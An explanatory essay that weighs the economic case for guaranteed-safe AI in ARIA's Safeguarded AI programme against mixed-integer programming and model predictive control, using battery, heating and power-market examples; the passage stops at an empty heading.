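# How much verified AI adds to conventional optimisation and control

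## The claim that guaranteed-safe AI will pay

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which a system is deployed only with a checkable argument that it meets a formal safety specification, given a stated mathematical model of its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the approach. Its supporters argue mainly that tests can miss a failure, and that the missed failure may be worse the more capable the system is. Some also argue that the approach would pay. They say that better control of power grids, supply chains and clinical trials would save a great deal of money, but that operators will not hand these over to software they cannot trust, and that a mathematical guarantee would give them that trust. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, has put £59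 million behind Safeguarded AI, a programme that rests partly on this economic argument.

### A battery, a cable and a controller

A hypothetical example is a battery the size of a few shipping containers on the edge of a town. One cable supplies both the town and the battery, and it can carry 10 megawatts (MW) without overheating. The battery's owner makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. A program called the controller sets the rate of charging every half-hour. It may be three lines of code (charge at night, discharge in the early evening) or a large neural network.

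A world model is a mathematical description of the parts of the controller's surroundings that matter for the task, such as how much energy the battery gains from an hour's charging and how the town's demand can change. It doesn't have to forecast demand exactly. It could, for example, specify only that demand rises by at most 1 MW within half an hour, whatever its current level.

The specification is the formal statement of what the controlled system must or must not do. Here, it requires that demand plus charging never exceed 10 MW. A specification can also limit a probability. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis for this work at ARIA, gives the example of requiring that the chance of the controller harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing stay below 1 in 10,000.

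A certificate is evidence that a simple, trusted program can check to confirm a claim. If demand is *d* MW now, it can reach at most *d* + 1 before the controller next acts, so the cable is safe as long as the battery charges at no more than 9 − *d*. For a neural network, the certificate would be a proof that the network's output stays at or below 9 − *d* for every possible value of *d*. Finding such a proof may take enormous computing effort, but checking it is routine. Dalrymple relies on this asymmetry to let an opaque AI system do the searching, since a faulty proof will fail the check.

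The guarantee is reliable only if the world model is accurate. At a demand of 6 MW, the certificate allows 3 MW of charging. If a street full of electric cars plugs in at once and demand jumps by 2 MW, the cable carries 11 MW and overheats, even though the certificate is still formally valid. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proven relative to it holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per half-hour step, this lower bound is 99.5 per cent over a day and 17 per cent over a year.

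### The methods already in use

Engineers could run such a battery long before anyone proposed verifying a neural network. One method is mixed-integer programming (MIP), which optimises over whole-number and continuous variables under constraints, usually linear ones. The whole numbers represent choices that can't be fractional, such as whether a power station is on or off, or whether the battery charges or discharges in each of tomorrow's 48 half-hours. A MIP solver looks for the cheapest plan and computes a bound on how much cheaper any other plan could be.

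Model predictive control (MPC) optimises a plan over a short horizon, perhaps the next six hours, carries out the first step, then measures the result and plans again. Like MIP, it uses an explicit model, and it will keep the cable within its limit if someone includes that limit as a constraint and the model is right.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from data, or from trial and error in a simulator, and can pick up regularities that nobody thought to write into a model. It counts as unverified if its only protection is tests, fixed limits, a fallback or a person who approves its actions. Many unverified controllers work well, but no argument covers the cases in which they haven't been tried.

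### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple's "gatekeeper" is a workflow for producing that argument with the help of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. It starts with the world model and the specification. Copies of a frontier model, each fine-tuned for its job, read scientific papers and operating data and propose changes to a shared store of mathematical models. Other copies discuss risks and benefits with the people affected and propose specifications. Human auditors review every change. Dalrymple would limit these assistants to roughly human ability. The controller and the proof search, whose results a mechanical checker can test, might go far beyond that.

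A separate training loop produces the controller, favouring neural networks whose behaviour is easy to verify. Another fine-tuned model then searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification in the world model. A formally verified proof checker accepts or rejects the resulting certificate, and only an accepted controller goes into service. An ordinary test of the battery controller might replay a thousand recorded days and count the overloads, whereas the gatekeeper's check has to cover every starting condition and every pattern of demand that the world model allows, including days unlike any on record.

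Since the world model may be wrong, the workflow also includes a monitor that compares incoming measurements with the model after deployment. A backup controller takes over if they disagree or if verification of the main controller fails. For the battery, the backup might stop charging. Dalrymple accepts that such a backup performs worse at the task in return for safety under a wider range of conditions. *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis that Dalrymple's successor, Ammann, published in May 2026, describes the main controller, monitor and backup as one system, with a certificate that covers their combined behaviour. The owner's income then depends on how often the backup is in control, which cannot be learned from a proof about the cable.

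### What ARIA set out to show

With its August 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA aimed to disprove by demonstration the view that guaranteed-safe AI is worth no more economically than mainstream AI. It offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase, and hoped that an operator would have a Safeguarded AI system in practical use by 2028.

Dalrymple's thesis had put the opposing view slightly differently, as the claim that nobody would use provably safe systems because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. That claim is about adoption, while the one in the call is about value, and a product can be worth having and still find no buyers. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a developer has to pay for thorough testing again with each new AI system, whereas specifications and verification methods, once they exist, can be reused for the next system at a much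 lower marginal cost.

ARIA gave seven criteria for a suitable area of application, and three of them bear directly on value. One is a need for high trust, meaning that automation and AI currently face serious barriers to adoption in the area because they are unreliable. Most of the economic argument depends on this criterion. If an operator will not install an unverified controller at any price, that controller is worth nothing to the operator however well it performs, and a guarantee that changes the operator's mind can be credited with the value of everything the controller then does. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the page of a project on batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps, makes this argument. The Oxford group wants to coordinate millions of these devices by multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn together by trial and error, and it holds that grid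 operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. That is a factual claim about operators, and ARIA did not test it by making it a condition for choosing a domain.

Another criterion is large-scale relevance: ARIA wanted domains where successful deployment should be worth billions of pounds in total. The remaining criterion is an existing baseline, meaning that there must already be some "approximate and/or costly" way of handling large instances of the problem. This is reasonable, because no one can measure a new controller's gain without a baseline. But it also favours domains where present practice is weak and almost any competent new method would look good.

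ARIA also wanted problems that are hard because they have many moving parts or are slow to compute, not because the science is missing. People developed MIP for such problems. Dalrymple allows for this in his account of a good domain. He imagines a family of problems of increasing size. The smallest is almost trivial, a middling one is of practical interest "but routine for baseline methods", a larger one strains what is practical today, and solving the largest would be a game-changer. In this picture, conventional methods already handle the middling problem, so the new value has to come from the larger ones.

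### Two baselines

The programme has two different baselines for success. For the machine-learning strand, Dalrymple promised a learned controller with verifiable safety bounds that would perform better than "non-certified baselines" and be more resilient to adverse events, though only in simulation. For the applications strand, ARIA promised tools that would improve performance and robustness compared with "existing operations".

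Existing operations are usually easier to improve on than a conventional controller. Suppose the town's demand peaks at 9 MW, and years ago an engineer capped the battery's charging at 1 MW at all hours so that the cable could never overload. The cap is safe but wasteful. When demand is 6 MW, the certified neural network charges at 3 MW, three times the old rate, and its makers can report a large improvement on existing operations. An MPC controller with the constraint "charging must not exceed 9 minus demand" would also charge at 3 MW, with no neural network or proof checker. Compared with that controller, the network adds only what it earns by judging prices better, which may be a little or nothing. Any real organisation has its equivalents of the old cap, such as old software or limits that no one has revisited, and any new system that removes them gets credit for the improvement.

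A non-certified baseline can be much harder to beat, and the reason is not specific to this example. Certified controllers are a subset of all possible controllers, so under the same conditions the best certified one cannot outperform the best one overall. It can still beat a rival that falls short of the best. It may also gain from the verifier during training because, as Dalrymple points out, a learner that never spends time on actions the verifier would reject can learn more efficiently. Conditions may also differ if an operator who trusts the certificate lets the certified controller run closer to the cable's limit than an unverified one. The guarantee itself releases idle capacity only in this last case, which is the most promising place to look for a payoff from the proof itself.

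"Non-certified" is a loose term. It covers both an excellent unverified learned controller and a fixed rule that nobody has certified, so a team could technically keep the promise by beating only the fixed rule.

ARIA's test also does not match the claim it wanted to refute. The sceptic compares guaranteed-safe AI with mainstream AI. Beating existing operations does not answer that, because mainstream AI might beat them by just as much. ARIA can fairly reply that existing operations are the real alternative where no operator will deploy mainstream AI, but this overlooks the MPC controller, which the battery's owner could install without trusting a neural network. As for the comparison with non-certified baselines, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, before it had chosen a team for the main phase of the work, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded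 AI pivot* (2025).

### Billions in total, hundreds of millions a year

The sums in these documents look inconsistent because some are total values and others are annual. Dalrymple's summary of the programme's aim describes a domain where full deployment has a net present value of billions of pounds, while his list of criteria, later in the same text, puts the benefits at "hundreds of millions of pounds per year". ARIA's call of August 2024 gives billions in total value, and Ammann's 2026 thesis gives only the annual figure. A reader comparing the call with the thesis might conclude that the ambition had shrunk tenfold.

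It need not have, because one figure is a stock and the other a flow. Net present value adds up a stream of future net benefits after discounting each for the wait. Dalrymple's thesis contains a discount rate, 5.33 per cent, which was the US federal funds rate when he wrote. He uses it in a game-theoretic appendix about rival AI developers, and does not apply it to the value of a power grid, but it will serve. At that rate, a pound due in a year's time is worth about 95p today, and a benefit of *A* pounds a year for ever, discounted at rate *r*, is worth

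*A*/(1 + *r*) + *A*/(1 + *r*)² + *A*/(1 + *r*)³ + … = *A*/*r*.

For £300 million a year this comes to £300 million ÷ 0.0533, or about £5.6 billion. Software is unlikely to produce benefits for ever, but they are still worth £3.6 billion if they stop after twenty years, and £3.3 billion if they last for ever but start ten years late. The match is weak only near the bottom of the range, where £100 million a year for twenty years is worth £1.2 billion. So dropping the larger figure from the 2026 thesis is not by itself a retreat. Ammann still names balancing energy grids among the domains where benefits run to hundreds of millions a year, even though the programme's applications now begin with cybersecurity.

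A more serious difficulty is that the sums include gains from better forecasting, better optimisation and newer software as well as from the proof. Dalrymple's annual figure is the benefit to be had "if humanity mastered automated control" of the phenomenon in question, by whatever means. ARIA's billions are the value of successful deployment in a whole domain, compared with existing operations. PSAL Oxford also quote a broad figure, the International Energy Agency's estimate that smart flexibility could cut the cost of reinforcing the world's electricity networks by $270 billion up to 2040. That estimate is for flexible batteries, cars and heat pumps, whichever kind of controller runs them.

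## Dividing a payoff between optimisation, learning and the guarantee

ARIA's two baselines, existing operations and non-certified controllers, can give very different payoffs for the same product. A certified neural network that replaces an old rule adds optimisation, learning and a proof together. Working out what each is worth requires knowing what the system would cost with some of them missing.

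### Four controllers and a formula

The comparison starts from present operation, which is how the operator runs the system today, including the old caps. A conventional or a learned controller could replace it, with or without a formal guarantee, which gives four options. For the battery on the edge of town, these would be an MPC controller and a neural network, each with and without a proof.

An MPC controller already has the cable's limit among its constraints, but that doesn't guarantee it will obey the limit. It can reach a state from which no available action keeps to the limit, or its solver can run out of time. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) set up simulated heating controllers to allow no violation of a house's temperature bounds. All of them violated the bounds, partly because a run could begin outside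 them. A conventional controller with a proof is therefore a separate option, though an easy one to overlook. The proof would have to show that, in every situation the world model allows, the optimiser has a safe action available and finds it in time.

The yearly value of each controller is its operating savings, minus its expected failure losses, minus the cost of models, proofs and upkeep:

*V* = (*C*₀ − *C*) − *pL* − *K*.

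Here *C*₀ is the yearly cost of present operation and *C* is the yearly running cost under the new controller. The probability of a serious failure in a year is *p*, and the loss if it happens is *L*. *K* is the yearly cost of models, proofs and upkeep, with one-off spending spread over the years of use. If present operation also sometimes fails, *C*₀ includes the expected loss from those failures.

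*K* is not zero for controllers without a proof. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran an MPC controller and a reinforcement learning (RL) controller in the same house. They estimate that either controller would need about four days of instrumentation and commissioning in a new house, plus about five days of control work for MPC or two for RL. Learning can therefore save money on engineering even if the running costs are the same.

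Value is measured relative to present operation, so the value of a conventional controller without a proof is the contribution of optimisation. The difference in value between a conventional and a learned controller is the contribution of learning, provided that both have a proof or neither has. The difference between an unproven and a proven controller of the same type is the contribution of the guarantee, including any performance that the designers gave up to make the proof possible. An analyst can therefore measure learning with or without a proof, and the guarantee on a conventional or a learned controller. The two measurements of each may differ.

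### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An operator now spends £100m a year. A conventional optimiser would cut that to £90m, including upkeep and expected failures. An unverified learned controller would run the system for £88m, but its 1 per cent yearly chance of a £300m failure would add an expected £3m, for a total of £91m. A verified learned controller would run the system for £89m. Its 0.01 per cent yearly chance of the same failure would add an expected £0.03m, and its models and proofs would cost £0.5m, for a total of £89.53m.

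The makers of the verified controller can truthfully claim three gains: £10.47m a year over present operation, £1.47m over the unverified controller and £0.47m over the conventional optimiser. The conventional optimiser would deliver £10m of the first gain without any learning or proof.

Suppose the conventional optimiser also has a proof, and the operator trusts it enough to run the equipment slightly closer to its limits. The total cost with this optimiser is £89.6m a year, and the verified learned controller's advantage over the best alternative shrinks to £0.07m.

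| Total yearly cost, with the gain over present operation in brackets | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | £90m (£10m) | £89.6m (£10.4m) |
| Learned | £91m (£9m) | £89.53m (£10.47m) |

The £0.07m lead would disappear if the models and proofs for the learned controller cost £0.57m a year instead of £0.5m.

### Why the split depends on the order

Optimisation accounts for the first £10m, since the operator could have had that much from a conventional optimiser. The remaining £0.47m comes from learning and the guarantee together. If the analyst adds learning first, the yearly gain drops from £10m to £9m, so learning is worth −£1m. Adding the guarantee then raises the gain to £10.47m, so the guarantee is worth £1.47m. If the analyst adds the guarantee first, it is worth £0.4m on top of the conventional optimiser, and learning adds the last £0.07m. The total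 is £0.47m either way, but the order determines how it is split and even whether learning's contribution is positive or negative.

This is because a proof is worth more on a controller that would otherwise fail more often. The guarantee's two values differ by £1.07m, more than twice the amount to be shared out. Interactions are not always this large. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) addresses the same problem for investment funds, dividing a return between the choice of countries and the choice of stocks. In its example, stock selection earns 3.0 or 3.1 percentage points, depending on the order.

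Liebeskind and colleagues' heating study is close to a published version of the two-by-two table, and order matters a good deal in it. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump, under MPC and under two RL algorithms. Each controller had a "soft" form, which could accept some discomfort to save energy, and a "hard" form, which penalised discomfort so heavily that the controller avoided it almost regardless of the energy required. With the largest discomfort weight tested in the soft form, the three methods differed in energy use by at most 2 per cent. Moving to the hard form raised energy use by 7 per cent for MPC and by 30 to 33 per cent for RL.

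Soft MPC used 2.16 kilowatt-hours per square metre and hard MPC used 2.30. Soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm, used 2.11 in its soft form and 2.81 in its hard form. Comparing hard MPC with soft RL would suggest that learning saves 8 per cent, while comparing soft MPC with hard RL would suggest that it uses 30 per cent more. Both comparisons confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the limit's strictness. The energy figures also leave out comfort, which the value formula would have to put a value on, and the size of the RL penalty depends on a cap that the researchers chose for the weight on discomfort. Since all the hard controllers broke the bounds, the study measures the extra energy used in trying harder to respect a limit, which may differ from the extra energy needed to prove that the limit will be respected.

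A common remedy for order dependence is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive. With two parts there are two orders, so the guarantee receives

½ × (£0.4m + £1.47m) = £0.935m,

and learning receives ½ × (−£1m + £0.07m) = −£0.465m. Together they make £0.47m again. Moehle and colleagues recommend this method because it is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares and the baseline add up to the result, the baseline is the performance with every part switched off, relabelling the parts changes nothing, and a part's share never falls when its marginal contributions rise or stay the same. The drawback is the number of cases: *n* parts require 2ⁿ simulations. Here that is only the four cells of the table.

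The average is still a convention. It gives half the weight to a route through the unverified learned controller, which some operators would never install. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats the Shapley value as one of a family of averages that differ only in how they weight the orders in which components are added, and such an operator could reasonably give that route no weight. The guarantee would then be worth £0.4m and learning £0.07m. An operator who distrusts neural networks can still buy the conventional optimiser, so the proof of the learned controller adds at most £0.47m, or £0.07m if a proven conventional optimiser is also on sale. The proof therefore shouldn't be credited with the full £10.47m that the controller delivers, even if the operator wouldn't trust the controller without it.

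A buyer needs to compare the verified learned controller only with the best available alternative, so the average isn't needed for a purchase. Shapley shares are useful for other purposes, such as dividing credit or a research budget between people who work on learning and people who work on proofs.

### Changing the failure probability

The ranking also depends heavily on *p*, the unverified controller's annual probability of failure, which is very hard to know. That controller costs £88m plus £300m × *p*. It breaks even with the verified one when £300m × *p* is £1.53m, which means a failure probability of 0.51 per cent a year, or about one failure in two centuries. Below that rate, the unverified controller is the cheapest of the four. At 0.1 per cent, for example, it costs £88.3m, which is £1.23m less than the verified controller. Above 0.51 per cent it costs more than the verified controller,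 above 0.53 per cent more than the proven conventional one, and above 0.67 per cent more than the plain conventional one. If the failure cost £3bn instead of £300m, the verified controller's total would rise to £89.8m, and the unverified one would match it at a failure probability of only 0.06 per cent a year.

Ten years of experience would hardly help the operator choose. A controller with a 1 per cent yearly failure rate has a 90 per cent chance of running ten years without a failure, and one with a 0.5 per cent rate has a 95 per cent chance. The operator would need nearly 600 failure-free years to rule out a rate of 0.51 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, though several identical installations could supply those years jointly.

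The narrowest comparison is equally sensitive to the verified controller's own failure probability. If that were 0.033 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent, the controller would lose its lead over the proven conventional optimiser. Ruling out a probability that high from operating experience would take about 9,000 failure-free years. The proof can't rule it out either, because the 0.01 per cent is an estimate of how often reality departs from the world model badly enough to cause the failure. A comparison should therefore give both the result and the failure probability at which the ranking reverses.

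### How comparisons go wrong

The most common suspicion about any reported gain is that the baseline was weak. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) points out that researchers who present a new method may unintentionally give competing methods poor settings or leave out the best ones. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, warns that a baseline can be weak if researchers did not select it by the same procedure as the new model. The usual sign of a weak baseline is a long account of how researchers tuned their own method, with only a line or two about the baseline.

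A study can't show how much learning adds to conventional optimisation unless it compares the two. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) reports that a new RL controller cut a university's energy use for cooling by 28 per cent, from 92.35 to 66.49 megawatt-hours. That saving is relative to the campus's existing rule-based controller, and the only other baseline was a simpler RL controller. The figure may be accurate, but without a conventional optimiser in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the saving is due to learning. A missing baseline can also make a simple method look like a bigger advance than it is. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026), a decision-tree controller clearly beat RL in a heating comparison, and roughly matched the best MPC controllers in most of the price scenarios.

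Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, propose a way to estimate how much learning could add before training a controller. They simulate an ordinary MPC controller and one that knows every disturbance in advance, then compare their control costs. If perfect knowledge hardly lowers the cost, learning can add almost nothing. This was the case for their chemical reactor, where it saved 0.3 per cent. A large gap justifies further study but doesn't show that learning will help, because the disturbances may be noise with no pattern to learn. To check the method, the researchers trained RL controllers and tuned both these and the MPC controllers systematically. RL beat MPC on one of five benchmarks, a cart balancing a pole on an uneven track with friction that the MPC model left out, with an average cost of 96.3 against 104.2. This result doesn't show that RL is necessary,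 since an engineer might get the same gain by adding that friction to the MPC model.

Perfect forecasts can also inflate the payoff in a simulation, which often reads tomorrow's weather or demand from the same file that it later uses to score the controller. In *Data-Driven Stochastic Optimal Control of Air-Conditioning Systems with Delayed Activation*, Bayer, Tempone and Wilkosz (2026) tested a controller on a year of Berlin weather against an easy baseline, a system that never switches off. The controller saved 0.41 per cent with the forecasts available at the time. It saved 3.33 per cent, about eight times as much, with forecasts built afterwards from the observed weather, which no operator could have had. They caution that the test doesn't separate forecast error from other sources of error.

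This error doesn't always favour the learned controller. Exact forecasts may inflate MPC's results most, because it plans directly on them. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a study of multi-energy systems in which RL beat a linear MPC controller when predictions were realistically imperfect. A better test gives both controllers forecasts with realistic errors. *Quantifying the benefit of load uncertainty reduction* (2024) suggests adding artificial noise in line with the past accuracy of practical forecasting methods.

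A study may also compare controllers that have unequal information or received unequal tuning and computing effort, and each controller can have an advantage. In the Brussels heating study, the MPC controller received exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat given off by the family. The RL controllers received no forecast of that heat, and received weather data for only five points up to 12 hours ahead. But the researchers ran a 128-trial search for each RL algorithm at each setting, while they kept the MPC controller's horizon fixed. They also limited its solver to two seconds, although the controller acted only once every 15 minutes. The near-tie in energy use was therefore between a better-informed MPC controller and more heavily tuned RL controllers, and the RL controllers caused twice the discomfort.

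To catch this, a reader has to list what each controller knew, how long it trained and how long it had to compute. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), which is about solving equations for fluids, recommends coarsening the standard solver until it matches the learned one in either accuracy or running time before comparing them. In the invented example, this would mean giving the conventional optimiser the same data and computing budgets, or entering the difference under *K*.

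Double counting shows up when the shares add up to more than the total. Suppose one team measures the guarantee by removing it from the finished controller, and finds £1.47m. Another team measures learning by swapping the proven learned controller for the proven conventional one, and finds £0.07m. Each subtraction is correct, but the shares add up to £1.54m, which is £1.07m more than the £0.47m the two parts brought in together. Adding each part separately to the plain conventional optimiser gives −£1m for learning and £0.4m for the guarantee, a total of −£0.6m, which is £1.07m too low. Double counting can also happen inside the formula, for instance if the running cost already includes an insurance premium and the analyst also subtracts the full expected loss.

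Finally, many reported gains have never been tested in a real building or plant. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) compares simulated with measured costs for controllers that managed home batteries and car charging. With model predictive control, the cost was €157.8 in simulation and €172.8 in the experiment. Part of the difference came from mismatches between the two versions of the program. For example, the simulated controller moved any predicted car departure after 15:00 back to 15:00, and the real one did not. When the researchers reproduced the errors in simulation, the cost rose to €165, which closed about half the gap. They add that they would hardly have noticed the errors without the simulation.

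Field trial results are noisy. Mulayim and colleagues ran each of their controllers for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, MPC saved 18.1 per cent of the heat pump's energy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.4 to 30.9. RL saved 20.9 per cent, with an interval from 2.6 to 38.3, and the residents reported discomfort three times. These intervals are too wide to show which controller saves more. In the invented example, the verified controller beats the plain conventional optimiser by about half a per cent of yearly cost, and a trial would have to run much longer, or cover many more sites, to detect a difference that small.

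## Measuring what mixed-integer programming already delivers

When the conventional optimiser is a mixed-integer program (MIP), an evaluator doesn't need a long field trial to estimate the most a rival could add, because the solver's bound caps any improvement. Power markets are a well-documented case. Their operators solve MIPs every day to decide which power stations to switch on and how much power each should produce, a task called unit commitment.

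### Three power stations and one hour

Suppose a town needs exactly 100 MW for one hour and has three power stations, with these invented figures:

| Station | Output when on | Cost of being on | Cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 to 80 MW | £400 | £20 |
| B | 20 to 60 MW | £600 | £30 |
| C | 10 to 40 MW | £200 | £45 |

The program has two variables for each station: *u*, which is 1 if the station is on and 0 if it is off, and *p*, its output in megawatts. The objective is to minimise the sum of *Fu* + *cp* over the three stations, where *F* is the cost of being on and *c* is the cost per MWh. The outputs must add up to 100 MW, and each station's output must stay between its minimum times *u* and its maximum times *u*, which forces the output to zero when the station is off.

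Three stations have only eight on/off combinations, so a person could try them all. SEMO's *Solver Choice in the SEM* (2011) describes the Irish market, which had 74 generators and 60 trading periods, giving a 1,337-digit number of combinations.

A solver starts with the linear relaxation, which is the same problem with *u* allowed to take any value from 0 to 1. Station A at full output costs £2,000, or £25 per MWh with the £400 spread over 80 MWh. Calculated the same way, B costs £40 per MWh and C £50. The cheapest solution to the relaxation therefore runs A at full output and takes the last 20 MW from B, with B one-third on, for a total of £2,800. This schedule can't be used, because a station must be either on or off. But every real schedule also meets the looser constraints of the relaxation, so none can cost less than £2,800.

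Next the solver branches by picking a fractional choice, here station B, and splitting the problem in two. With B on, the relaxation has A at 80 MW and B at 20 MW for £3,200, and the town could use that solution because nothing in it is fractional. With B off, the relaxation costs £3,000 but has C half on, so the solver splits again on C. If C is off too, A can supply only 80 MW, which doesn't meet demand. If C is on, A at 80 MW and C at 20 MW cost £3,100.

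The solver can use bounds to discard the remaining four combinations without trying each one, because every schedule that uses B costs at least £3,200, whether or not it also uses A or C. The £3,100 schedule is therefore the cheapest.

Solvers also try to raise the bound before they branch. Station A can't meet demand alone, so B or C must be on, and their values of *u* must add up to at least 1. Every real schedule obeys this constraint, called a cut, but the first relaxed solution violates it. Adding it lifts the opening bound from £2,800 to £3,000. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott, in *A Mixed Integer Programming Solution for Market Clearing and Reliability Analysis*, describe the program that PJM, the operator of a large power market in the eastern United States, began using in August 2004. One of their problems had 593 generators, 48 hours and about 638,000 variables. They could solve almost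 all of PJM's problems closely enough without branching, by adding enough cuts and wording the constraints carefully.

### The gap as a cap on any rival

Operators usually stop before they have proved that a schedule is the cheapest. They watch the optimality gap, which PJM's program computes as

gap = (cost of the best schedule so far − bound) / bound.

If the town's operator had stopped after the first split, the best schedule found would have cost £3,200 and the lower of the two bounds would have been £3,000, a gap of 6.7 per cent. Even without finding the £3,100 schedule, the operator would have known that no schedule could save more than £200.

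This is true of a schedule from any source, including the most capable AI system anyone could build, as long as it has to meet the same demand from the same stations at the same costs. The gap is therefore a guarantee relative to a model, like the certificate for the battery's cable, but it limits how much anyone could still save.

Streiffert and colleagues put acceptable gaps at 0.1 per cent for PJM's day-ahead market and 0.5 per cent for the later study that checks whether enough stations will be running. In the problem with 593 generators, the objective came to about $260m, so a 0.1 per cent gap was about $260,000 for one run, and the program runs every day. The objective also includes what customers bid for their power, so 0.1 per cent of it isn't 0.1 per cent of the fuel bill. An evaluator should convert a gap into money before comparing it with a claimed saving.

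In the previous section's invented example, the verified learned controller beat the conventional optimiser by £0.47m on a cost of £90m, or 0.52 per cent. If the optimiser used MIP and had an optimality gap of 0.1 per cent, a better search could explain at most £0.09m of the saving. At least £0.38m would have to come from a better forecast, a more accurate model, fewer failures or cheaper upkeep.

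The cap can also expose a false saving. Streiffert and colleagues planned a week hour by hour at a cost of $99.91m with a gap of 0.34 per cent, so a better hourly plan could save at most about $340,000. To cut computing time, they then tried longer time steps for the later days. The plan with the longest steps was 0.80 per cent cheaper. No hourly plan could save that much, so the longer steps must have left some costs or constraints out of the problem.

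The cap applies only to the total. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren point out that schedules with similar total costs can leave individual generators with very different profits. A station's owner may therefore care a great deal about a choice within the gap that barely changes the total cost.

### What the operators saved

Before MIP became fast enough, US operators used Lagrangian relaxation. It sets a price for power in each hour, schedules each station at its most profitable output at that price, and adjusts the prices until supply meets demand. It can't quite match supply to demand with the town's three stations. At just under £40 per MWh only A is worth running, and at just over £40 B also runs at its full 60 MW, so supply jumps from 80 to 140 MW without passing through 100. The program then needs further rules to repair the schedule. PJM's version also couldn't compute a gap, so its output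 didn't show how far a schedule was from the best one.

Streiffert and colleagues, who worked for PJM and its software supplier, ran both methods on the same problems. In a day-ahead case with 885 generators, the two schedules cost almost the same. The article gives the difference as $5,682, though its printed totals differ by $44,318, with the old method slightly cheaper. Even the larger figure is only 0.02 per cent, the same as the gap the MIP solver reported. In the week-long study, however, the MIP schedule cost $99.9m, 16 per cent less than the old method's $119.0m. Streiffert and colleagues warn that the two methods' costs are usually much closer in such studies, and that a more sophisticated version of the old method might have avoided the problem.

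Single cases vary so much that yearly totals are more useful. Shortly before PJM switched to MIP, it estimated savings of $56m. In 2010, staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale power markets, surveyed the market operators. FERC (2011) reports that PJM put its savings at about $60m a year in the day-ahead market, after running the old and new software on the same problem, and at another $100m a year in the real-time market. California's operator estimated savings of $27m a year from introducing MIP along with a new market design. It later tightened the gap at which its solver stops and estimated that this saved another $25m a year, which suggests that even a gap of a fraction of a per cent can be worth closing. These are the operators' own estimates, which FERC's staff collected but did not audit.

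PJM's day-ahead comparison has the best design of these, because it holds the problem fixed and changes only the method. SEMO, the operator of the Irish market, did the same for 154 past days and published more detail. MIP found a cheaper schedule on 83 per cent of the days, and on those days it saved 0.591 per cent, or €35,356, on average. That scales up to at most €10.7m a year, since it doesn't subtract the extra cost of MIP's schedules on days when the old method did better. The estimate is rough because SEMO picked many of the days for unusual features, such as price spikes or high winds.

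Even this did not save fuel. The Irish market schedule determined payments, while a separate program, which already used MIP, determined how the stations ran, so the cost of running them was the same whichever solver produced the market schedule. When the market schedule became cheaper, the payments that make up the difference between the schedule and real operation rose from €34m to €37m. Consumers' costs rose on 57 per cent of the days, because a cheaper schedule can still produce higher market prices. Consumers' costs fell in 10 of 13 later comparisons on live market data. SEMO concluded that it could promise lower scheduling costs, but not lower prices.

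Reported savings are much larger for MISO, the operator for much of the American Midwest, which won the 2011 Franz Edelman Award for operations research. The award citation, INFORMS's *MISO*, puts the region's savings at a total of $2.1bn to $3.0bn from 2007 to 2010, or roughly $525m to $750m a year. It mentions MIP as the method that decides when each power plant runs, but attributes the savings to the new markets as a whole, including better reliability and less need to build. According to INFORMS's *MISO Applies Operations Research to Energy and Ancillary Services Markets*, the figures come from MISO's own yearly study of the value of membership. Judging by the summaries in RTO Insider's *MISO value proposition study*, that study appears to use utilities operating on their own as its baseline.

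A utility on its own needs more spare power stations than one that can borrow from its neighbours, whichever algorithm schedules the stations. Sharing capacity accounted for $2.9bn to $3.9bn of the more than $5bn in benefits that MISO claimed for 2024, according to Great River Energy's *MISO’s value proposition exceeds $5 billion in 2024*.

A narrower outside estimate comes from *Generation Cost Savings From Day 1 and Day 2 RTO Market Designs* (Reitzes, Fox-Penner and colleagues, 2009), which followed the same 302 generating units in the MISO region from December 1999 to November 2007. It used regression to separate the effect of market changes from that of fuel prices. When MISO moved from bilateral trading to central scheduling of all plants in 2005, the cost of fuel and sulphur dioxide permits fell by 2.61 per cent, or about $172m a year. That is a quarter to a third of the average yearly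 saving behind the award. The estimate leaves out savings on new power stations, and because it compares costs before and after the change, it may include improvements that would have happened anyway. COMPETE, a coalition in favour of competitive electricity markets, sponsored the work. Most importantly for a comparison with AI, the estimate covers the gain from scheduling all the plants together, and a worse algorithm might have delivered much of that gain.

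MIP also saves engineering effort, which belongs under *K* in the value formula. Adding a rule about how stations may run can take months of work on the algorithm with Lagrangian relaxation, but in MIP it often means adding a few constraints. SEMO cites an estimate that a MIP program costs a third as much to modify. A learned controller that needs retraining and a new proof whenever the market rules change would have to compete with MIP's lower modification cost.

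### Checking the bound

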